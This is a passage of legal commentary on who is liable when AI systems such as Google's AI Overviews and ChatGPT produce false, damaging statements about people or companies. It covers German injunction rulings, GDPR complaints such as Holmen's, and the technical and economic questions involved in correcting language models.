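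On 2 February the publishers' lawyers wrote to Google by post and email, demanding that it stop making the claims and promise to pay a penalty if it repeated them. Google replied the same day that it could not process complaints sent to that email address and referred them to an online form, which they completed. A search on 10 February still produced very similar text. On 24 February Google asked for more information. At some point before the judgment the Overview changed to include a warning not to confuse the shop with the dubious company.

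### Google's defence

Google argued that it was only running a search engine, whose software automatically gathered what others had published and displayed it in answer to a query. It said that the links showed users where the information came from, and that users knew not to blindly trust AI-generated text. Google concluded that no reasonable user would think it vouched for an Overview's contents, and that it therefore had to act only if someone told it about an obvious violation.

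Google argued that the publishers' complaint had not revealed one. It said it could not know whether they had ties to other companies, and that their letter had not explained why the remaining accusations were false. Google also found it unclear why the claimants were affected, since by its account the Overview did not name the publishing house and named the other company only in brackets. These objections have some force. A business that does cheat its customers also has reason to ask Google to remove warnings about it, and a company that accepted every such denial would hide a lot of accurate information.

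Google also defended the substance of the Overviews. It submitted reviews by customers who had paid for subscriptions they never received, and forum posts complaining about unjustified payment reminders and name changes. It said machine learning had since revised the text, so there was no longer any danger of repetition or any need for an urgent order. At the hearing it added that liability would make it impossible to use AI in search engines, but the judges found it had not substantiated this claim.

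### Direct and indirect interferers

Before a German court orders someone to stop an infringement, it has to decide how that person was involved. A direct interferer causes the infringement by their own act. An indirect interferer willingly contributes to it, for instance by supporting or exploiting someone else's independent act, despite having the legal means to prevent it.

Almost any internet service could be an indirect interferer under this definition, so the courts hold such a service liable only if it breaches a duty to check. How much it must check depends on what a court can reasonably expect of that kind of service.

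Suppose the angry client posts on a discussion forum accusing Harrowby of theft. The client is a direct interferer, and Harrowby can seek an order against him whether or not he believed what he wrote. The forum's operator, an indirect interferer, does not have to search its pages for libels, but it must investigate when she sends it a sufficiently specific complaint. That normally means asking the client for his side.

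Google wanted the Munich judges to treat it like a forum, but they classed it as a direct interferer because they considered each Overview to be Google's own statement.

### Why the summary was Google's own statement

LG München I first distinguished the Overviews from a list of search results, which shows links and short extracts. The Overviews reworded the results under headings that appeared on none of the source pages, opened by answering the user's question with a yes, and closed with advice. The court held Google responsible for what the AI produced because Google had introduced it, offered it to the public, and alone could influence its algorithms.

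The judges put more weight on the content. None of the linked pages connected the publishers with the other companies or alleged that they kept switching between those names. If Google had shown only ordinary search results, the judges doubted that the law firm's article would have appeared at all, let alone as the leading source, because it had nothing to do with the publishers.

The first reason covers more Overviews than the second. If new wording and a new structure are enough, nearly every Overview is Google's own statement, even one that faithfully summarises its sources. If the decisive point is that no source made the accusation, Google is directly liable only when its system invents, merges or misreads something. The supposed connection with the other companies met both tests, so the judges did not have to choose between them.

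The judges came closer to choosing when they considered accusations that resembled customer reviews, such as the claim of demanding payment twice. Google argued that it had only linked to what others had written. The judges replied that Google had adopted these claims, at least to the extent that it had used them to write its own statements in words the reviews did not contain. By that reasoning, Google would be liable for an Overview that accurately paraphrased the angry client's blog, much as it would be under the common law's repetition rule.

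The passage is short, though, and in it the judges did not return to the Federal Court of Justice's advice to be cautious about finding adoption. The passage would be a natural target for an appeal. In the headnotes to a later published copy of LG München I, the editors nonetheless used the broad version and described AI-generated overviews as the operator's own content, without requiring that the overviews add anything to their sources. Such headnotes are not part of the judgment, but lawyers often read them first.

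The reviews did not help Google prove the accusations either. Because the claims were damaging, Google had to make a credible case for them, and posts by unknown customers on sites that do not verify reviews were not enough. Many of the reviews were also about other problems, such as a magazine that never arrived, rather than the publisher tricking customers into subscribing.

### The rulings on search results and autocomplete

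Both sides relied on two judgments of the Federal Court of Justice about Google. In the 2018 case, two people wanted Google to stop displaying links to forum posts that insulted them. The Federal Court refused to make a search engine check pages before listing them. It reasoned that nobody could find their way around the internet without search engines, and that a general duty to check would threaten search engines' existence. A search company also has no relationship with the people who write the pages and usually cannot investigate what they say, so it has to act only after a specific complaint reveals a violation that is obvious at first glance.

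The Munich judges thought neither reason applied to an Overview. Users can manage the amount of information online with ordinary search results, so an AI summary may be convenient but isn't essential. Google can also check whether its own summary matches a web page without contacting the page's author, if necessary by automated means.

This is a strong answer when the system has made the mistake. Comparing the Overview with the law firm's article would have shown that the article did not mention the publishers. But the same check would not expose the angry client's lie about Harrowby if an Overview repeated it accurately. Google would know no more about the truth of that accusation than if it had only displayed a link to the blog. The Federal Court's concern about investigating strangers' claims therefore still has some force for accurate summaries, even if the Overview is a dispensable feature.

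The 2013 ruling on autocomplete is harder to distinguish. A food supplement company and its founder complained that Google suggested adding "Scientology" and "fraud" to his name. The Federal Court accepted that Google was responsible in principle for the suggestions because its own program had generated them from users' earlier searches. But it treated Google's wrong as a failure to prevent harm, and held that Google normally had to act only once it knew about a possible violation.

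Autocomplete suggestions were therefore Google's own content, but Google did not become liable as soon as someone saw them. The Munich judges replied that an Overview goes considerably further. An Overview weighs the available material and formulates an answer, while a suggested search term helps a user ask a question. The difference is real because a reader who sees "fraud" beside a name may wonder whether the accusation is true, while a reader who sees "Yes" followed by a list of deceptions has been told that it is.

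The difference between an answer and a suggestion is a less obvious reason to remove the need for a complaint. A higher court could accept that an answer does more damage and still hold that offering a summarising tool is lawful, and that Google is at fault only for failing to correct a particular error. This is probably Google's best argument on appeal. The publishers could reply that Google's autocomplete reflected what people had searched for, whereas nobody had supplied the false connection in the Overview.

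### Source links and readers who could check

In its argument about links, Google assumed that users would treat an Overview as a starting point. The judges accepted that users could open the sources and might know they should. But a speaker does not normally escape liability just because a listener could have discovered the truth with more research.

The judges at LG München I compared an Overview with the front page of a newspaper. German courts recognise that some people read only the headlines, so a publisher can be liable for a headline that makes a complete false statement even if the article inside corrects it. The courts have applied the same rule to website teasers. The judges found that the Overviews were likewise complete in themselves and gave users no reason to check further. They also noted that the feature would lose much of the usefulness Google claimed for it if everyone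 had to open every link before believing an Overview.

The comparison fits these facts particularly well because the first source did not confirm the accusation. A user who opened it would have found a warning about another company, and might even have assumed the two were the same business, since the Overview alleged that the publishers often changed their names.

The judges did not decide how much a prominent warning would help. Each Overview carried an AI label, and a menu symbol opened a box with more information about the source, but the judges found nothing in the text suggesting it might be unreliable. In a later case, Google could argue, as OpenAI did in Georgia, that a clear warning beside the accusation changes how a reader understands it. The front-page rule would still be an obstacle, because a reader given only a general warning that AI makes mistakes would not know that this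 particular answer is wrong.

### The gap if nobody answers for a new statement

The judges also considered how accepting Google's defence would affect the publishers. The publishers could not sue the law firm, which had written an accurate article about someone else, or the other websites, which had never alleged the connection. If Google had to act only on obvious violations, it could ignore any false statement that took some effort to disprove, leaving the publishers with no adequate remedy against anyone. The English decisions on search snippets might leave a claimant in the same position.

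This is a good argument against applying the 2018 rule for search results to AI Overviews. Someone libelled on a linked page can at least try to sue the person who wrote it, but if the system created the accusation, the only option is to sue the operator.

However, the argument does not prove that Google must be a direct interferer. A court could also close the gap by requiring Google to investigate every specific complaint, obvious or not. The publishers would then have had a remedy, because they had complained and Google had left much the same accusations online. This solution would not cover the period before a victim finds out.

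### The hosting exemption

The hosting exemption in Article 6 of the Digital Services Act, the EU regulation on online intermediaries, protects a company that stores information provided by a user, unless the company knows that the content is illegal and does not quickly remove it. The United Kingdom has kept older rules that give similar protection.

Under the Act, anyone who uses an intermediary's service to seek information or make it accessible is a recipient of that service. Google could therefore argue that website owners are recipients of its search service and that their pages supply the information in an Overview. This argument is plausible for a quoted sentence but fails for the connection between the publishers and the other companies, because neither the website owners nor the user who typed the shop's name and the word for a scam had provided that information.

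The Munich judges dealt with the exemption briefly, holding that Google could not rely on it because Google was a direct interferer and had done more than host content. This reasoning is a little too quick, because the exemption is a rule of European law and its scope should not depend on a category of German law. In *Google France* (2010), a dispute about advertising keywords, the EU's Court of Justice asked whether a service had played a neutral role, meaning one that was merely technical, automatic and passive. An Overview is automatic, but a system that composes a new accusation is hard to describe as passive, so the judges would probably have reached the same result under the European test.

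The exemption would not necessarily have protected Google from an injunction. Article 6(4) allows national courts to order a company to end or prevent an infringement even if it qualifies for the exemption. The judges cited this provision when they held that the Act does not displace German law on such orders. The exemption would matter more if the publishers sued for damages, because Google could use it to resist damages for any period before it knew about the false statements.

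Two other European laws did not affect the result. The General Data Protection Regulation protects only natural persons, and the claimants were publishing companies. A person defamed by an Overview can also use data protection law, so Harrowby would have an option that the publishers lacked. The judges read the EU's AI Act as allowing at most a complaint to a supervisory authority, in addition to any claim under national law.

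### An opinion that nobody holds

The Munich judges treated some of the accusations as opinions rather than purely factual statements, including the claim that the publishers were known for dubious practices and the accusation about subscription traps. This favoured Google, because German law protects opinions more strongly than false statements of fact.

Google still lost when the judges weighed its freedom of expression against the publishers' right of personality. The accusation concerned the publishers' core business of selling publications to customers, and relied on a connection with other companies that the judges had to treat as false. The Federal Court of Justice had held in March 2026 that a critical review can be lawful even if the reviewer gives no verifiable reasons. LG München I distinguished that case because the Overview had given reasons and those reasons were wrong.

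The judges also gave Google's freedom of expression less weight because nobody held the opinion expressed. In their view, offering AI-assisted search was mainly a business activity and only secondarily a way of taking part in public debate.

Google could object that the court was inconsistent, because it treated the Overview as Google's own statement when deciding liability but as nobody's conviction when deciding how much protection the statement deserved. The two positions are compatible if responsibility depends on who controls and offers the system, while the special protection of opinions exists for people who want to express what they think. But the court's approach does not account for the reader's interests. Someone deciding whether to buy a subscription has an interest in a summary of other customers' experiences, whoever or whatever wrote it. If an Overview accurately reported many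 complaints and fairly called a shop unreliable, a court that considered only Google's lack of conviction would undervalue it.

This probably made no difference in the publishers' case, because the false connection had already weakened the protection of the opinions, and readers have little use for a warning about the wrong company.

### What the judges prohibited and refused

The order lists the forbidden claims separately for each publisher and refers to the Overviews in which they appeared. Google faces the same maximum penalties for a breach as xAI did in Hamburg. Google asked the judges to limit any ban to Germany, but they declined because the EU's rules on jurisdiction also require other member states to recognise such judgments. A claimant with an English judgment has no such guarantee of recognition in California.

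The judges considered the order necessary even though Google had revised the Overview. Google had not signed a promise backed by a penalty, and it said the text varied from one search to the next. The judges concluded that the algorithms might produce the accusations again.

The judges refused two of the requested prohibitions. One concerned the supposed link with a debt-collection firm, which the publishers had offered no evidence to disprove. The other concerned the claim that the publishers sold subscriptions and collected debts in a dubious way. Neither Overview contained that claim. Readers might have drawn that conclusion from the rest of the text, but the judges would not ban Google from prompting an opinion that readers form for themselves. As a result, the publishers each had to pay 10 per cent of the court costs, and Google the remaining 80 per cent.

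The publishers did not have to prove how many people saw the Overviews or that they had lost any customers. They asked only for an injunction, not damages, so the case does not establish that Google must pay whenever an Overview is false. The evidence was also limited. The publishers relied partly on a sworn statement that they had no ties to the other companies, and Google produced nothing substantial to contradict it.

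### Whether Google was liable before the complaint

The most important question the judges left open is whether Google has a duty to check an Overview before anyone complains. If Google is a direct interferer in the full sense, it infringes the publishers' rights as soon as a user sees the false text. In paragraph 45 of the judgment, however, the judges wrote that one might consider requiring a check only after someone points out that a statement may be unlawful. They did not need to decide the question because the publishers had complained by email and through Google's form.

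This is hard to reconcile with the rest of the reasoning, since a duty to check is normally a condition for holding an indirect interferer liable. The judges may have wanted to leave room for a compromise, in which an operator would be liable for its system's statements as its own, but only from the time of a complaint. Under that compromise, Google would still have had to compare the Overview with its sources after a complaint that a statement might be false, even if the violation was not obvious.

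If a complaint is necessary, someone in Harrowby's position must tell Google about the false report of a conviction and give it time to react before she can get an order, even if a client has already read the report. If a complaint is not necessary, she can still send a warning letter, but Google cannot defeat her claim by correcting the text promptly while refusing to sign a promise not to repeat it.

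On 24 September 2026, a regional court in Aachen followed the Munich judgment without clearly settling the point. Pfitzer (2026) recounts the case in *Google haftet für den KI-Modus*. The claimant was a doctor who had been a professor at a university hospital until June. In August a colleague searched for his name with the German word for "released from duties". Google's AI Mode, which gives longer answers than an Overview, stated that the hospital had suspended him, that he had a criminal conviction and that he had fought several cases in the employment courts. All of this concerned another former professor.

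The doctor wrote to Google the same day, and Google replied that it would take no action. It did not change its position after a lawyer's letter on 15 September. The court prohibited three versions of the text less than four weeks after the doctor learned of the problem. It held Google responsible because Google provided the AI search, but it also relied on the fact that Google knew about the error and had refused to correct it.

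The Aachen judges added that Google could easily have checked the statements. They wrote that if Google had put the doctor's objections to its own AI, it would have learned that the statements were false. This test is questionable, because a model may agree with an objection whether or not the objection is right. Comparing the answer with its sources, as the Munich judges suggested, is more reliable. That would probably have been enough here, since the sources concerned a different man.

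### The contrary view in Berlin and the Frankfurt case

Four days after the Munich judgment, the judges in the Berlin perfume case described the same feature very differently. They applied trade mark law, but SKW Schwarz's *When AI Answers Are No Longer Privileged* (2026) identifies the same underlying question in both cases, namely when a platform must treat an AI feature's output as its own statement.

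LG Berlin II found that a reasonable user does not expect Google to create its own content. Such a user recognises an Overview as a new format for search results and understands that the AI has summarised other people's pages. The judges thought this would hold even if the text did not expressly refer to its source. On the question of control, they thought the content of an answer depended on what third parties had published and how well it matched the query.

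The courts therefore disagree about how people read an Overview and how much control Google has over it, and both findings would matter in any lawsuit over a false statement. Neither court cited a survey of users. The Berlin view is less persuasive when an accusation appears on no other website. Each court described part of Google's control over the process. As the Berlin judges observed, Google does not choose the individual sentences, but it does decide how the system uses its sources and whether to display an answer.

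An earlier case in Frankfurt took a different legal route. heise online's *Lawsuit against Google AI* reports that the Frankfurt Regional Court was willing, under certain conditions, to treat errors in AI texts as an impediment to competition. In September 2025 an association of doctors had asked the court to prohibit an Overview about penis-lengthening surgery because one sentence suggested that surgeons cut through part of the penis. They actually cut the ligaments that hold it in place.

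The doctors relied on the competition-law rule that a dominant company must not unfairly obstruct other businesses. The judges accepted that false information in an Overview could in principle break this rule, but they refused the injunction because the Overview went on to explain that the surgery involved the ligaments, so it was not false when read as a whole. This is consistent with the Munich judgment, in which the judges also considered the complete Overview but would not let Google rely on pages that a reader had to open separately.

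Competition law can help where the right of personality cannot. The Overview about surgery did not name any doctor or clinic, so nobody could easily claim that it had injured their reputation, but it might still have driven patients away. heise online connects the case with website owners' wider fear that people will read Google's summary and never visit their pages. However, the rule applies only to companies with market power, so it could be useful against Google's search engine but not against a small chatbot company. A private person like Harrowby would normally gain more from an ordinary personality claim.

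### Google's appeal

Google announced in June 2026 that it would challenge the Munich ruling. *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who said that the case concerned "specific and narrow errors" and not the basic way AI Overviews display web content. That description fits the part of the judgment about the invented connection, but not the judges' other reason, which was that Google had rewritten and reorganised the material, as every Overview does.

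A party to a German court case normally has one month from receiving the full judgment to appeal, so Google's deadline should have passed during the summer. As of December 2026, there appears to be no public confirmation that Google appealed, and no public report of a decision on appeal. Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit concerning false AI-generated statements in AI Overviews* lists the injunction as in force.

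Any appeal would go to the Munich Higher Regional Court, the last court of appeal in interim proceedings. Only a full lawsuit could allow the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, to consider whether its autocomplete ruling covers AI Overviews. Google can force the publishers to bring one, but it would then risk a final judgment that in practice applied to all its Overviews. It might prefer to wait for a case in which its system had accurately summarised a source.

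## Arve Hjalmar Holmen's complaint and European data protection law

Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian who has never held public office or faced a criminal charge, asked ChatGPT who he was. It answered that he had murdered two of his sons and tried to kill the third. In March 2025 he complained to Norway's data protection regulator instead of suing OpenAI for defamation, so he did not have to prove that OpenAI had published the story or that anybody else had read it. As of December 2026, there appears to be no decision on his complaint.

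### The invented murders

The Vienna-based campaign group noyb (2025), which represents Holmen, quoted ChatGPT's answer in its complaint. The answer falsely stated that two boys aged seven and ten had died in a pond near the family's home in Trondheim in December 2020, and that Holmen was serving a 21-year sentence for killing them. But Holmen does come from Trondheim and has three sons, and the gap between the boys' ages was close to the real one. The complaint does not establish whether these details came from the model's training data or were partly coincidental.

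Holmen feared that people who know him might see the answer. "Some think that there is no smoke without fire," he said, according to the BBC's *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children*. Holmen is the only reader mentioned in the complaint, so an English or Australian court would have found no publication.

When Holmen contacted OpenAI, the company sent a standard reply. noyb asked the regulator to order OpenAI to delete the answer and to fine-tune its model (train it further) to give accurate results about him. It also suggested a fine. noyb conceded that newer versions of ChatGPT, which search the web, might be less likely to repeat the story. The Decoder reported that OpenAI said it was still reviewing the case.

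### Accuracy, correction and erasure

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies in the EU and Norway, and the United Kingdom has kept its own version. It covers almost anything a company does by computer with information about an identifiable living person. Most of its duties fall on the controller, whoever decides why and how to process the information. In *Google Spain* (2014), the EU's Court of Justice held that a search engine is a controller of the personal data on the pages it lists, even though other people wrote those pages. An AI company therefore gains little by arguing that it is not the author of an answer. It would also struggle to argue that false answers fall outside the law, because the GDPR gives people a right to have inaccurate information about them corrected.

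noyb based Holmen's complaint on Article 5(1)(d), which requires personal data to be accurate. The controller must take "every reasonable step" to erase or correct inaccurate data without delay, considering the purpose for which it uses the data. This duty applies even if nobody has complained. OpenAI could argue that ChatGPT's purpose is to generate plausible text and that it tells users the output "may not always be accurate". noyb treats that warning as an admission that OpenAI cannot comply. In May 2024 a task force of European regulators took the preliminary view that warnings alone do not satisfy the accuracy duty, because users are likely to take ChatGPT's answers as fact. OpenAI has a better argument in the word "reasonable". A company that has taken every reasonable step may not have broken the rule even if its system still makes a mistake, so the duty is closer to Quebec's fault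 rule than to the strict liability of English defamation law.

A person can also ask the company to correct inaccurate data under Article 16 or erase it under Article 17, and the company normally has a month to respond. noyb had tested these rights in Austria a year before Holmen's complaint. Its *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it* (2024) describes a complaint on behalf of an unnamed public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT repeatedly got wrong. Max Schrems, the group's founder, told Fortune (2024) that he was the complainant. OpenAI replied that it could not correct the date and could block it only by blocking everything else about him. noyb says the company also failed to disclose what data it held on him or where it came from, as Article 15 requires.

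A wrong birthday does not damage a reputation, so Schrems could not have brought a defamation claim over it. But under the GDPR it is inaccurate data, just like the invented murders. The seriousness of the error still matters when a regulator sets a fine or decides how much effort to reasonably expect of the company.

Someone who asks for erasure may have to prove that the information is wrong, because Article 17 makes an exception for freedom of expression and information. In *TU and RE v Google* (2022), two people wanted Google to remove links to articles they said were inaccurate. The Court of Justice held that they had to supply evidence that a significant part of the content was manifestly inaccurate, but did not need a court judgment first. If a chatbot repeats the angry client's claim that Ines Harrowby steals, she may find it harder to prove the claim false than she would if the chatbot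 had invented a criminal conviction, which is much easier to disprove.

### Journalism, compensation and fines

Article 85 of the GDPR requires each country to exempt journalism from data protection rules where this is necessary to protect freedom of expression. Otherwise people could use those rules to force newspapers to disclose their files or delete embarrassing stories. The Court of Justice interprets journalism broadly, but in *Google Spain* it said that a search engine did not appear to process data solely for journalistic purposes. A chatbot that answers questions about private citizens would probably not qualify for the exemption for the same reason. A newspaper that uses a model to help write an article has a much better claim to it.

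Article 82 of the GDPR gives people a right to compensation, including for distress. The leading case, *UI v Österreichische Post* (2023), also concerned a statistical guess about a person. Austria's postal service had used an algorithm to predict people's political sympathies from social and demographic data. The service inferred that one man probably favoured a party whose views he rejected, which offended him even though it had not shared the prediction. The Court of Justice held that a breach of the GDPR does not by itself entitle anyone to compensation. Claimants must prove that they suffered damage, however minor. In a later ruling, the court added that the defendant must disprove its own fault and that compensation must not be punitive.

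Under these rules, Holmen could ask a Norwegian court to compensate him for his distress even if nobody else saw the answer. But awards for distress alone are often small and might not cover the cost of suing.

Regulators can fine a company up to €20 million or 4 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for breaching the accuracy duty, but they must show that the breach was intentional or negligent. The money goes to the state, so a fine would punish OpenAI without compensating Holmen.

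### Whether a model's weights contain personal data

An answer that names Holmen and his home town is plainly personal data, but it is less clear whether the model itself contains any. A model consists mainly of weights, the numbers that its developer adjusts during training. If the weights contain personal data, the right to erasure could apply to the model; otherwise, the developer has to deal only with its training data and the answers.

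In July 2024, Hamburg's data protection regulator published a discussion paper arguing that language models do not store personal data. Its example was a sentence stating that a woman called Mia Müller has lied. A model splits the text into fragments, such as "Mü" and "ller", and training turns them into abstract numbers that, the regulator argued, no longer refer to anyone. It concluded that the model learns how often fragments occur together, and nothing about Müller herself. In its view, people could still demand corrections to a chatbot's output, but not to the model.

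Binns and Edwards reject this reasoning. They point out that GPT-4 handled "Müller" as a single unit, and that a modern model represents a name differently depending on the words around it, so it can distinguish Mia Müller from a footballer with the same surname. Encrypted text is unreadable too, but it remains personal data for a company that holds the key. Researchers have located the parts of a model that produce particular facts. Binns and Edwards accept that Hamburg may be right about people with no presence online, whose names a model links only to general patterns.

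The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, took a middle position in a December 2024 opinion, saying that regulators must assess each model separately. A model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of anyone extracting information about people in the training data, or obtaining it by asking the model questions, is insignificant. The Board also said that a regulator could order a company to erase an unlawfully developed model if milder measures would not be enough. The opinion carries more weight than the Hamburg paper, but it does not bind courts.

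Neither position fits Holmen's case well, because the Board's test concerns information that was in the training data, and presumably no document there said that Holmen had killed his sons. noyb argues that a company may not hide false information from users while continuing to process it internally. That argument is persuasive when a model has learned a libel from a website. But when the model generated the story itself, it is hard to identify what OpenAI is still processing apart from the saved conversation, which OpenAI can delete without changing the model.

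### Ways of correcting a model

A company can find and correct a false entry in an ordinary database, but Binns and Edwards explain why this does not work for a language model. People can phrase a question in countless ways, small changes in wording can produce different answers, and the model's output is partly random. A company can test a thousand questions about Holmen and still miss one that produces the false murder claim again.

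The simplest measure is a filter that stops certain text from reaching the user. Alexander Hanff, a privacy advocate, found that ChatGPT was generating false statements that he was dead. OpenAI responded with what he described as a filter on his name. He considered this inadequate and demanded that the company delete two of its models, which it apparently did not do. A filter on an exact name blocks answers about other people with the same name and misses answers that describe the person in other words. Companies have nevertheless blocked names to reduce their legal risk.

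OpenAI's filters have improved since it answered Schrems. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026), the findings of four Canadian regulators, records that the company can now block particular details about a public figure without blocking the rest. OpenAI acts on a request only if it can verify that the information relates uniquely to the person asking, which is often impossible for someone with a common name. So if a model attributes her namesake's conviction to Harrowby because they share a name, she may be unable to get the mistake corrected for the same reason.

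OpenAI can also prompt its model to search the web when someone asks about a person who has requested a correction. The answer then depends on what the search finds. If the most prominent page about Harrowby is the angry client's blog, the model could repeat the client's lie instead of inventing an accusation. A search for Holmen may find only reports of his complaint, which the model could misread.

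A developer can go further by removing the disputed material from the training data and retraining the model, but this is far too expensive to do for each complaint. OpenAI instead filters out people's verified information before it trains its next model. This helps if the old model learned a false story from a document, but it does little for Holmen if no such document existed. A model that has learned less about him might also guess more.

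Machine unlearning is a cheaper alternative to retraining that adjusts an existing model so that it behaves roughly as if it had never been trained on certain documents. Removing more information this way tends to make the model perform worse on other subjects. Binns and Edwards suggest that unlearning may work best for people who, like Binns, appear online often enough for a model to have learned about them but not so often that there are too many sources to remove. OpenAI told the Canadian regulators that removing a person's information from a trained model in this way was not currently feasible. When a false statement did not come from any document, there is no source for either unlearning or retraining to remove.

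A related technique, knowledge editing, changes the weights that produce a particular fact. The model can still give the new fact when a user rephrases the question, and researchers say they have inserted tens of thousands of facts into one model, but an edit may damage other answers. Editing suits Schrems's complaint better than Holmen's because Schrems's birthday has one correct value. To correct the story about Holmen, OpenAI might have to add true details about a private man's family to its model, and he may not want them there.

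Since none of these methods guarantees a correct answer, regulators must decide how much effort is reasonable. Binns and Edwards propose weighing the seriousness of the harm against the cost of the remedy, which would favour Holmen over Schrems. The Canadian findings suggest what a regulator might expect. Three of the four offices found that OpenAI had broken its accuracy duties under Canadian privacy law with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which it has since retired. OpenAI had not assessed how accurate the models were about individuals, its warnings were not prominent enough, and it did not consistently give sources that users could check. A company could correct all three failings and its chatbot could still produce the false statement that Holmen is a murderer.

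### The *Russmedia* ruling

An advertisement posted on a Romanian website on 1 August 2018 falsely claimed that a woman was offering sexual services (SCL, *ECJ rules online marketplaces are responsible for personal data in user ads*, 2025). It included her photographs and telephone number. The site's operator, Russmedia, removed it quickly after she complained, but according to Mondaq it had already spread to other websites. A host that acts this quickly can normally rely on the EU's hosting exemption.

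The Court of Justice ruled on 2 December 2025 that the exemption does not release an operator from its duties under the GDPR. It treated Russmedia as a controller because the company published the advertisements partly for its own commercial purposes. EU Law Analysis (2025) notes that the court cited terms of use that gave Russmedia wide freedom to exploit what people posted.

The court also required operators to check advertisements before publication. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Data protection* (2025), an operator must identify advertisements containing sensitive data and verify that the advertiser is the person described or has that person's explicit consent. Without consent, the operator must refuse the advertisement unless another GDPR exception applies, according to PwC's *ECJ*.

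A chatbot's operator already had a weak claim to the exemption. After *Russmedia*, it would keep its data protection duties even if a court classed it as a host. The ruling may matter more to social networks. If a user posts ChatGPT's story about Holmen, the network might be a controller of that post, depending on its terms and how it uses the material.

It is less clear how the duty to check in advance would apply to generated answers. Sensitive data under the GDPR includes information about health, sex life and political opinions. A separate article restricts the use of data about criminal convictions, and *Russmedia* did not concern an accusation like the one against Holmen. A chatbot also has no advertiser whose identity the operator can verify. If the operator needed consent for every sensitive detail, its chatbot could not name a minister's party unless the operator relied on the exception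 for information that people have clearly made public themselves. A court would probably adapt the duty, perhaps by requiring the operator to screen answers about private individuals for sensitive claims.

### What the regulators have done

Norway's regulator confirmed receiving Holmen's complaint on the day noyb filed it. By 30 June 2025 the Irish Data Protection Commission had taken over as lead authority, according to noyb's log of the case. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", a company deals mainly with the regulator of the country where it has its main or only EU office, and OpenAI's is in Dublin.

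noyb had tried to prevent this. It argued that OpenAI made the decisions about its model in the United States and had only a small sales operation in Dublin, with 22 employees visible on LinkedIn. It accused the company of seeking "protection by inaction" from the Irish regulator. The argument had some support, since the European Data Protection Board had advised in February 2024 that an office counts as a main establishment only if it takes the decisions about the data and can have them implemented. But the transfer suggests that it did not persuade the regulators.

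The Austrian complaint also ended up with the Irish regulator. According to noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, the Austrian regulator attempted conciliation in May 2024 and concluded in September that the case was not solely its responsibility. The Irish regulator passed the complaint to a complaints unit in January 2025. In late October 2026, noyb's list of its cases, *Artificial Intelligence*, still showed it as pending after two years and five months. Holmen's complaint was also pending in late November, and noyb's log had no entry after June 2025, though the log would not show any work the regulator had done without telling the complainant.

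Italy's regulator acted faster, fining OpenAI €15 million in November 2024 over ChatGPT for breaches that included failing to identify a legal basis for training. On 18 March 2026 a judge in Rome annulled the fine because the regulator no longer had authority over the case. Tribunale di Roma (2026) held that the regulator should have transferred the proceedings once Ireland recognised OpenAI's Dublin office on 15 February 2024, even for breaches that were already complete. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) calls the regulator's decision the only final enforcement decision in Europe about ChatGPT's launch.

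The same article credits regulators for what they achieved informally. Within weeks of Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT in 2023, OpenAI added a privacy notice, an age check and a way to opt out of training. Ireland's Data Protection Commission advises companies before they launch new AI products, and its *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) describes this programme as voluntary and distinct from formal inquiries. The programme may prevent some errors, but it cannot produce a decision on Holmen's complaint.

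Long delays are common in data protection cases of all kinds. Rijo (2026), in *Norway took 2,453 days on Xandr, then cut the fine*, found that Datatilsynet, the Norwegian regulator, had recorded no step on 1,702 of the days it spent on a case against Xandr, an advertising company. Datatilsynet reduced the fine because of its own delay. The Irish Times' *Google fine of more than €400m a win for data protection watchdogs* (2026) links a penalty announced in September to complaints going back to 2018. Regulators are also receiving more complaints. Datatilsynet reports that complaints from individuals have risen by 105 per cent from 2024, and that people write many of them with AI tools.

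An EU regulation adopted in 2025 sets deadlines for cross-border investigations, generally 12 to 15 months, but it does not apply until April 2027. In the meantime, Holmen could sue OpenAI, since the GDPR lets people go to court in the country where they live without waiting for a regulator, but he would then face the court costs he avoided by filing a complaint.

### Companies and the two liability directives

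The GDPR does not protect companies or associations, so Campact, the Munich publishers and a firm like Wolf River Electric could not have used it. However, a director named in an accusation the system generated could complain personally.

The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. The directive would have made some claims easier to prove, for example by letting courts presume that a company's fault had caused an AI system's output. It would not have created a new right to sue for a false statement, and its rules on disclosing evidence covered only high-risk systems, which general chatbots usually are not.

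The new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, makes manufacturers liable without fault for defective software, including AI. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, personal injury, damage to property or loss of data, not for injury to reputation. Holmen could use the directive only if the answer had caused him a medically recognised psychological injury. He would also have to show that the software itself was defective, not just the information it supplied, because under the directive's preamble information is not a product. Under the previous directive, the Court of Justice rejected a claim by a newspaper reader who had followed a printed health tip and left grated horseradish on her foot for hours instead of minutes.

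## What each liability rule gives developers reason to do

A company that has to pay for its system's false outputs has a financial reason to prevent them, but the strength of that reason depends on when it has to pay. Under strict liability, it pays no matter how careful it was. An operator faces this rule in England, Australia or Ontario if a court classes it as a primary publisher. Under a negligence rule, the company pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. Private claimants must prove negligence in most American states, and Quebec and German law also require fault before a court awards damages. Under a notice rule, the company pays only if it learns of a false statement and fails to correct it in time, which is roughly the position of a secondary publisher or a host. Under immunity, such as Section 230 gives to services that qualify, it doesn't pay.

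### One example under four rules

The figures in this example are invented. A company's chatbot gives 100 million answers about named people each year. One in 100,000 is false and damaging, or 1,000 answers a year. Each does $10,000 of harm, for a total of $10 million. Most victims never find out or cannot afford to sue. Five per cent bring a claim, and each of the 50 claims costs the company $100,000 in compensation and lawyers' fees. For $2 million a year, the company could add a check that halves the number of false answers.

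Under strict liability, the 50 claims cost the company $5 million. The check would prevent half of them and save $2.5 million, so it is worth buying.

Suppose that under the notice rule, a prompt correction ends 60 per cent of the 50 claims. The remaining 20 cost the company $2 million. The check would save $1 million of that, which is less than it costs to run, so the company does better to leave it out and correct errors as people report them.

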